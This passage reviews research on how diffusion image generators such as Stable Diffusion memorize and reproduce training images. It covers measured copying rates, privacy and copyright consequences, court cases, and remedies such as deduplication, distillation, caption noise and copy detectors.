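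Yarkoni and colleagues found template copies without using training captions. They combined 108 short product phrases, such as "unisex T-shirt", with simple descriptions such as "floral" or "galaxy", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They identified 67 templates, with at least one appearing for 43 of the phrases, and traced many of them to product photographs on shopping sites. To check their judgement, they showed 70 volunteers a source photograph with two generated pictures, and the volunteers' choices generally agreed with theirs.

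The same phrase could lead to several templates, and different phrases could lead to the same one, so a memorized picture on the web doesn't always have a single caption that retrieves it. Somepalli and colleagues similarly found that adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced a particular sofa about 20% of the time.

Some templates persist even without a caption. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion v1.4 remove it without a prompt. The process sometimes settled on one scene for thousands of rounds. Two of these scenes were furnished rooms that shops use to display wall art. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* had already traced these rooms to duplicated images in LAION. Other scenes included stock photographs and brand watermarks. Similar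 images of these exist on the web, which suggests memorization but doesn't prove that the model trained on those images.

### Copying with ordinary prompts

Searches that start with the most duplicated images are a poor guide to how often people get copies in normal use. Other studies have used random training captions or prompts written by real users. For example, *Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated one picture with Stable Diffusion 2 from each of 5,000 random captions and found 67 whose CLIP similarity to a training image was above 0.85.

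| Study | Model | Prompts | Similarity cutoff | Training images searched | Share above cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 9,000 random captions | SSCD 0.5 | 12 million | 1.9% |
| *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* | Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 100,000 user prompts | SSCD 0.5 | about 400 million | 1.2% |
| Reißinger and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | 5,000 random captions | CLIP 0.85 | 12 million | 1.3% |

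The three percentages are close but measure different things. CLIP mainly compares what pictures show, so two different photographs of the same subject may count as a match. SSCD requires a closer match in appearance, but plain textures can cause errors. But all three searches covered only part of the training data, so they must have missed some copies. Somepalli and colleagues searched 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the total. The table therefore can't show whether removing duplicates made version 2 safer than version 1.

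The figure for user prompts is the most relevant to everyday use. If it were exact, someone who generated 100 pictures would get about one with a close match in the training data. Many of those matches would copy only part of a training image, such as the background or a single object.

Prompting a model with a random training caption usually doesn't reproduce the image that caption came from. When Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 such captions, none matched the training image whose caption they had used. Some matched other training images, apparently because a phrase in the caption was strongly associated with those images.

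Those experiments also link copying to repetition, but only for close matches. The training images behind matches scoring above 0.5 occurred 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for random images. When Somepalli and colleagues included the nearest training image for every output, regardless of score, the average was 3.1. A few heavily repeated images could account for much of the 34.1 average, so it may not be a typical count.

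Certain prompts also produce copies repeatedly. Reißinger and colleagues generated 75 more pictures from each of their 67 captions, and 41% of the new pictures also passed the CLIP cutoff. An average risk of about 1% can therefore mean a negligible risk for most prompts and a high risk for a few.

Short prompts written by real users can lead to copying. Yarkoni and colleagues searched two collections of user prompts for their product phrases and found them in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, less than 0.2% of each. They then selected 35 short prompts containing these phrases and ran them on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and 15 led to a copied template. Because of this selection, 15 out of 35 is not an estimate for users in general.

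### What newer models reproduce

Evidence on current generators is limited. Yarkoni and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 in the June 2026 revision of their paper. All three still produced some recognizable templates, though less than older models did. They show examples but give no rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

They also reused phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion v1.4. This approach can show that an old template survives in a newer model, but it can't find images that only the newer model memorized. Some copying may have become harder to recognize. Given one prompt for a beach towel, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the original product photograph, but it generated a person in the same pose.

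Other recent papers describe exact copying as rare in newer models, but their evidence comes from older ones. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-duplicate copies are hard to obtain from "modern models" and that only about 25 clear cases were collected. The newest model in its comparison is Stable Diffusion v2.1. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also says verbatim copying is much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data, citing Webster's 2023 tests.

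Developers' efforts to reduce copying are hard to assess from outside. Stability AI removed duplicates before training Stable Diffusion 2 by comparing short fingerprints of the images. Somepalli and colleagues note that OpenAI had also tried to reduce copying in DALL-E 2 by removing duplicates. Midjourney has not disclosed its training data. Because its version 4 made so few exact copies, Webster guesses that the company removed duplicates, but other explanations are possible.

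Outside researchers can compare a closed model's pictures with images on the web, but without access to the training set, they can't confirm that it contained a matching image or count the copies. The tests by Yarkoni and colleagues don't cover OpenAI's or Google's image generators, so they can't show whether those generators also copy templates.

### From the laboratory to the web

Laboratory experiments correctly predict that repetition increases copying, but their repetition counts don't apply to web collections. In López Amado and colleagues' experiment with 11,512 rows, copying began at about eight occurrences, or 0.07% of the rows. An image that occurs 100 times among 160 million makes up a share about 1,100 times smaller, yet Stable Diffusion copied some images at roughly that level.

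Captions are the most likely reason, since the main alternatives to a repeated image in a text-to-image model are images with similar captions. Nasr and colleagues also gave the model each image's caption and tried 500 times per image, whereas an unconditional model can produce the image only by chance.

Laboratory and web datasets may differ less in the number of times a model sees a repeated image during training than in the share of the data that image makes up. The laboratory results suggested that copying started at around 1,000 exposures. An image that occurs 100 times in a dataset would reach that number in ten passes over the data, and one that occurs 1,000 times would reach it in a single pass. Even this comparison is rough, because a larger network may need more or fewer exposures before it starts copying.

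The size of Stable Diffusion's training set is uncertain. Nasr and colleagues give 160 million images, while Somepalli and colleagues describe training first on more than 2 billion images and then on 600 million. The number of times an image appears, and its share of the training set, depend on which stage of training is considered.

Some experiments fall between the two scales. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that another group had fine-tuned on 200 LAION images, each repeated 200 times, along with 120,000 distinct ones. The training data has real captions and is far more varied than the small laboratory sets. But each repeated image makes up 0.125% of the training rows, about 2,000 times the share of an image that occurs 100 times in the web collection.

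A larger dataset reduces copying overall but doesn't protect every image. Nasr and colleagues extracted 1,280 different training images from models trained on halves of CIFAR-10, using about a million outputs. They extracted 109 from Stable Diffusion using 175 million outputs, although they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Somepalli and colleagues found no clear copies among 100,000 pictures from a model trained on ImageNet, but they did find copies among pictures from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on far more images. Differences in captions and duplication probably matter more here than dataset size.

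Most laboratory studies repeat identical files. Near-duplicates with slight changes in brightness or noise seem to act almost like exact copies, but product templates vary much more. Yarkoni and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of a coffee mug in which they had replaced part of the picture with different patterns. The model reproduced the rest of the photograph exactly when the replacements were crude. When they used realistic product pictures, it repeated individual objects and blended parts of different photographs instead of making exact copies. Partial repetition can lead to partial copying that a test for whole images would miss.

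How researchers choose images also limits what their results imply for the whole collection. Nasr and colleagues tried 350,000 images, about 0.2% of the 160 million. If repetition increases the risk of copying, their rate of one copy per 3,200 captions is too high for a typical image. But their total of 109 undercounts the images Stable Diffusion can reproduce, because it leaves out template copies and nearly all less repeated images.

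A valid extraction proves that a model memorized something, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it didn't. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) discusses this problem mainly for language models. Because of this limit, neither the selected images nor the random prompts give a reliable total of what a web-trained model has memorized.

### People, rights holders and the courts

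People whose pictures circulate widely are the most exposed to having them reproduced. Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject, 17% showed products and 14% were logos or posters. All the people in their published examples are public figures.

Image generators can also reproduce pictures of private individuals, especially those who have modelled for product photographs. Yarkoni and colleagues entered the prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" and got back a shopping site's picture of a real model. That person may have agreed to advertise a T-shirt but not to appear in generated pictures. A user who typed only a product name would have no reason to suspect that the person in the picture is real.

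For photographers, artists and companies, the main issue is copyright. About 35% of the extracted images had an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% had no notice, but copyright may still protect them. A few had licences that allow reuse with credit, which the model doesn't supply.

Courts have not settled how copyright law applies to memorized images. In 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI, holding that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because the model does not store the images. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal.

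The extraction results complicate the High Court's reasoning. For most training images, there is no evidence that the model can reproduce them, but its parameters clearly contain enough information to reproduce a small number. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* also stresses that models memorize only some of their training data, so a single answer for the whole model may be too simple.

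In the United States, a group of artists is suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. According to Reißinger and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that the artists' copyright claims could proceed, but the ruling didn't decide whether the companies infringed. Other suits depend less on memorization. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a claim by Evox Productions, a car photography company, that developers used at least 100,000 of its pictures for training without permission. That claim could succeed even if no model reproduced any of the pictures.

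Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. A new picture of a famous character would not count as a copy in the extraction studies, but it may still infringe copyright. Low rates of memorization therefore don't remove a developer's legal risk.

Developers may also be liable for what their systems produce. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in a case before the European Union's top court, an adviser to the court thinks Google may be liable for copyright infringement in its Gemini model's responses. The case concerns news articles, and the opinion is not a judgment. If courts applied the same reasoning to images, even rare copies could expose a developer to claims.

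## What reduces copying of repeated images, and at what cost?

Removing duplicates before training is the most direct way to reduce copying of repeated images, and it seems to lower picture quality little, if at all. However, it is less effective for images that share only some of their content, and models can still copy images that occur only once. Other remedies change how the model trains or check its pictures as it generates them. Most of these affect the whole model, not just its handling of repeated images.

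### Removing duplicates before training

To remove near-duplicates, a program compares the CLIP or SSCD encodings of the images and keeps one image from each group of similar ones. Comparing every pair is difficult because a collection of $n$ images has about $n^2/2$ pairs, or 45 quadrillion for 300 million images.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the developers reduced the number of image pairs they had to compare. They sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. With $n$ images in $K$ clusters of equal size, this leaves about $n^2/(2K)$ pairs. On a small part of the data, a search with 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs. The images in the remaining pairs had fallen into different clusters, so the developers clustered the data in five different ways and searched all five clusters that contained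 each image.

Using five clusterings raised the share of pairs found to 97%, with about 1/200 as many comparisons as a full search. If each clustering had missed a random 15% of the pairs, five would have found 99.99%, so some pairs are evidently hard to catch with any clustering.

OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its training images through deduplication. Before this, it had generated pictures for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies of training images. Almost all of these were simple vector graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data. One was a drawing of a clock, which appeared with the hands at various times.

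After deduplication, the same search found no copies, even when the developers compared every generated picture with the whole training set. A test of 50,000 pictures still can't rule out a true copying rate of up to about 0.006%. The test was also milder than the one Nasr and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion, because theirs focused on heavily duplicated images.

When the developers trained two models with identical settings, human evaluators slightly preferred the one trained on deduplicated data. The developers had worried that removing so many images would harm the model, since images of clocks showing different times might help it learn to draw a particular time.

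Stability AI used a similar method for Stable Diffusion 3, with SSCD and 16,000 clusters. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) compares two small models trained to measure the effect. The researchers removed exact duplicates from both training sets, and near-duplicates with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 from only one. They searched both models for copies as Nasr and colleagues had done, counting groups of at least ten nearly identical pictures.

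Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of potentially memorized images fivefold. The count was based on repetitive output rather than confirmed matches with training images, and the test models were not Stable Diffusion 3 itself. *You Don't Need All That Attention* did test Stable Diffusion 3, using 500 prompts that researchers had collected because earlier versions copied images in response. Only 39 led to an SSCD similarity above 0.3. This is encouraging, but testing those prompts can't detect images that only the newer model memorized. Deduplication also may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the newer model has a different architecture.

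Deduplication helped much less on CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 of its 50,000 images, retrained and generated about a million pictures. The number of training images copied at least once fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. This comparison is rough because the 1,280 figure came from sixteen models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, while the paper describes only one retrained model.

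Nasr and colleagues expected deduplication to work better on web collections, where they had found a stronger link between copying and duplication. The results from OpenAI and Stability AI support this. CIFAR-10 is small enough for models to copy many images that have no close duplicates, and removing duplicates doesn't help with those.

Deduplication removes only the extra copies of repeated images, but it can also affect the other images. If the length of training stays the same, the program presents each remaining image more often, by 12% in the CIFAR-10 experiment and by a third if a quarter of the data is removed. Replacing the duplicates with new, distinct images would avoid this, and the experiments on variety within a class suggest that it would reduce copying further.

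### Does deduplication protect privacy?

Deduplication can't guarantee that a model won't reproduce a particular person's photograph. Imagen copied three images that occurred only once in its training data, and models can memorize common parts of images even when no whole image is repeated. A search for whole-image duplicates can also miss product templates, which still appeared in the output of models trained on deduplicated data.

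A few remaining copies may also matter. Nasr and colleagues added images of random noise, called canaries, to a training set and tested whether they could tell from the model's loss which ones they had added. Some canaries got the highest possible score on this test after being added only twice. Someone with access to the model could tell that these canaries were in the training data, but this doesn't mean the model could reproduce them. Random noise is very unlike a photograph, so ordinary images may be harder to detect.

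A formal guarantee would require a method such as differential privacy. It limits how much one training row can affect the result: adding or removing the row can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. For an image with $m$ copies, the limit for all of them together is only

$$e^{m\varepsilon},$$

so the guarantee weakens rapidly with repetition. Deduplication would therefore be useful even in a model trained with differential privacy.

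Differentially private training usually limits each image's influence on every update and adds noise to the update. Nasr and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, but training failed even with $\varepsilon$ around 50. At that value, the guarantee allows one image to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, which is practically no protection. Training also failed when they used only one of the two changes. They mention other work that succeeded with small diffusion models, so the problem may not be fundamental.

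Deduplication removes the heavily duplicated images, which are the worst cases, and Nasr and colleagues recommend it despite its limits. It is a good way to make copying rarer, but developers shouldn't rely on it to protect confidential images, such as medical scans.

### Training a student that copies less

The student models that Jiang and Zou trained to imitate their teachers copied less than the teachers did. The usual purpose of such training, called distillation, is speed, because the student can generate a picture in one or a few steps. Jiang and Zou used consistency distillation, which repeats the following exercise:

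1. The program adds noise to a training image.
2. The teacher removes a little of the noise, which gives a slightly cleaner version of the same picture.
3. The student predicts the finished image from each version, and training reduces the difference between its two predictions.

If $x_{k+1}$ is the noisier version, $\hat x_k$ is the teacher's cleaner version and $f$ is the student, the loss in its simplest form is

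$$\|f(x_{k+1},t_{k+1})-f(\hat x_k,t_k)\|^2 .$$

The student could get a perfect score by producing the same output for every input, so its design forces it to return the input unchanged at the lowest noise level. Its predictions at higher noise levels must then agree with those at lower levels, down to the finished picture.

Jiang and Zou distilled the teachers they had trained on a few repeated classes and many unrepeated ones. The students generated each picture in one step. The last two columns of the table give the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity to the training set.

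| | Copying rate, teacher | Copying rate, student | Similarity, teacher | Similarity, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, repeated classes | 74.54% | 33.51% | 0.898 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10, unrepeated classes | 0 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.475 |
| ImageNet, repeated classes | 7.35% | 0 | 0.637 | 0.412 |
| ImageNet, unrepeated classes | 0 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.236 |

On ImageNet, the copies disappeared and FID improved slightly, from 25.22 to 24.84. The 95th percentile of similarity also fell sharply, so the reduction in copying doesn't depend on the 0.6 cutoff. On CIFAR-10, a third of the student's images in the repeated classes were still copies.

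Distillation retrains the whole model, but in these experiments it greatly reduced similarity to training images in the repeated classes and hardly changed it in the others. However, distillation reduced copying by a larger factor when the training data had no deliberate repeats. When Jiang and Zou distilled teachers trained on small CIFAR-10 subsets without such repeats, the copying rate fell by a factor of 8 to 48, compared with 2.2 in the repeated CIFAR-10 classes.

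Part of the benefit may depend on generating in a single step. In a separate comparison, Jiang and Zou gave the students two steps and added fresh noise when generating with the teachers. They conclude that the students still copied substantially less by both of their tests. However, with 3,000 training images, the SSCD copying rate was about the same for the teacher (39.08%) and the student (39.55%). The distance-ratio test found less copying by the student (3.21%) than by the teacher (14.60%), so the student may have made recognizable but less exact copies. With 6,000 images, the SSCD rate was 33.12% for the teacher and 11.11% for the student.

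### Why might a student copy less?

Jiang and Zou analyse a simple two-layer network with a random first layer and a trainable second layer. Some of the directions in which training can change the network's parameters capture structure that many images share, while others mainly help to fit single images. They calculate how strongly the student's loss responds to each direction, excluding a small response common to all directions. In their numerical example, less than 1% of the total positive response falls on the directions that store single images. The student's updates therefore concentrate on shared structure and largely miss the individual images.

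The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the main experiments, the students started with the teacher's parameters, so one might expect stored images to survive if the updates don't change the parameters that encode them. Perhaps the student can't use that information when it has to generate an image in one step.

The analysis also doesn't cover repeated images. A repeated image appears in many training rows, so the directions that store it could resemble those for shared structure, and the student might learn them too. This could explain why so much copying remained in the repeated CIFAR-10 classes, although Jiang and Zou don't test this explanation.

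Distillation can also reduce image quality, especially if the teacher memorizes heavily. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, distillation reduced the copying rate from 57.34% to 26.05% but worsened FID from 6.34 to 8.45.

The student's design also affects copying. Students with a different depth from the teacher, or with random starting parameters, copied almost nothing, but the picture quality of those with random starting parameters declined later in training. A student that matched the teacher kept improving, but its copying also rose gradually. Developers may therefore have to choose between a student that copies very little and one that generates the best pictures.

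Two other forms of distillation also reduced copying but harmed image quality much more, raising FID from 22.68 to 43.66 in one case and from 14.29 to 46.91 in the other. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, consistency distillation reduced copying only modestly. With 600 unrepeated pairs in the training set, mean similarity fell from 0.361 to 0.338, and the images matched their prompts slightly less well.

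### Stopping training early

Models usually learn to generate good new pictures before they begin copying, so developers can try to stop training before copying starts. Favero and colleagues suggest tracking the loss on images left out of training. This loss falls with the training loss at first, but the two diverge when copying begins. In their run on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, FID was lowest at about the same time, so stopping there avoided copies without reducing quality. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION.

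If the training set is too small, there may be no point at which stopping training both prevents copying and leaves a model that produces good output. Favero and colleagues tested this with synthetic strings that follow a known grammar. A model trained on 256 strings produced grammatical strings only once it had begun copying its training data. Stopping earlier would have prevented the copies but left most of the output ungrammatical. With 16,384 strings, the model produced new grammatical strings well before it began copying.

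Early stopping affects everything the model learns, and it may still fail to prevent copying of heavily repeated images. The earlier analysis of training time suggested that a model starts copying these images sooner than others. If so, the best stopping point for most of the data would be too late for them.

In the experiment by López Amado and colleagues where copying began at about eight occurrences, a developer who checked only for copies of unrepeated images would have wrongly concluded that training had stopped in time. Average loss could also be misleading if repeated images make up only a small share of the data.

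### Changing the captions

In text-to-image models, developers can weaken the link between an image and its caption. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* compares several ways to do this during training or generation. The table shows the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity for the model fine-tuned on LAION-10k with a repetition factor of 5 and unchanged captions; lower values mean less copying.

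| Change to the caption | During training | During generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| 20 additional captions for each image | 0.470 | – |
| Random noise added to the encoded caption | 0.598 | 0.639 |
| Caption sometimes replaced by random words | 0.580 | – |
| Random words inserted or substituted | 0.669 | 0.555 |
| A word of the caption repeated | 0.644 | 0.602 |
| Random numbers inserted | – | 0.568 |

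Additional captions were the most effective change during training. Random words didn't help at all when inserted during training, but they were the most effective change during generation. This may be because a model trained with random words learns to ignore them, while a model trained without them no longer recognizes a caption that contains them.

These changes affect more than repeated images, since varied captions also reduce similarity when no images are repeated. To target only repeated images, the researchers suggest finding groups of near-duplicates and rewriting only their captions. This would keep useful variants such as the clocks in OpenAI's data, and developers could use a looser definition of a duplicate because they wouldn't have to delete anything.

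Varied captions moderately increased FID when repetition was high. The increase may overstate the loss of quality, because less copying can raise FID even if the pictures look no worse.

Xu, Li and colleagues (*FPAN*, 2025) add strong noise to parts of the encoded caption. During fine-tuning, each word or word fragment receives noise with probability $P$ and is otherwise left intact. They tested this on Stable Diffusion v2.1 with 10,000 random web images. The table shows the results for one noise strength.

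| Probability of noise | 95th percentile of similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 | 18.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 16.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 17.44 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 22.49 |

The method reduced similarity without worsening FID when the probability of adding noise was no more than about one half. When every part of the caption received noise, similarity fell a little further but FID rose considerably. Xu and colleagues didn't deliberately repeat any images in this experiment, so the benefit isn't specific to repetition.

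### Detecting and filtering copies

A detector can check each picture before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues built one that uses the spiky activations described earlier. If the standard deviation of the activations in one layer is high, the picture is probably a copy.

The detector was tested on three models, with 500 copies and 500 new images for Stable Diffusion and the ImageNet model, and 100 of each for the CIFAR-10 model. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random copy scores higher than a random new image.

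| Model | AUC | Copies found with 1% false alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.067 seconds |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.015 seconds |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.020 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues' detector doesn't need a prompt, so it also works on models without captions. On Stable Diffusion, it was as accurate as an older method that compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and it took half as long. On CIFAR-10, another detector that works without prompts found only 1.3% of the copies at the same rate of false alarms.

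The share of flagged pictures that are copies also depends on how common copies are, and they are rare in normal use. Suppose 1% of 10,000 generated pictures are copies. At the accuracy measured on Stable Diffusion, the detector would find 96 of the 100 copies and wrongly flag 99 new pictures. If only 0.1% were copies, it would flag about ten copies and 100 new pictures. These false flags are acceptable if the system simply generates a replacement, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a particular picture is a copy. Accuracy may also be lower in practice, at least on CIFAR-10, where the test left out borderline cases.

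*Broken Memories* detects memorization and corrects it during generation. It reports that memorization makes the model's internal calculations numerically unstable, which often leaves visible defects in the image. The method checks for this instability at each step and intervenes when it appears, without changing the prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, detection had an AUC above 0.999, and the memorization rate after correction was 0.0%. The method added about 0.01 seconds per image.

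Developers can also compare each finished picture with a list of known duplicates or with the entire training set, and reject close matches. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* recommends this as a final safeguard. Only searching the entire training set can catch copies of images that were not repeated. Both methods can mistakenly reject new pictures, particularly ones with simple textures. Developers may want to exempt some subjects that users expect the model to reproduce, such as famous paintings.

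Blocking prompts is simpler but less reliable. Midjourney stopped users from requesting pictures by the photographer Steve McCurry, but people can often get around such filters by rewording the prompt, and an ordinary prompt can also produce a copy. Filters on prompts or finished pictures leave the memorized images in the model, so anyone who can download and run it can remove the filter and generate those images.
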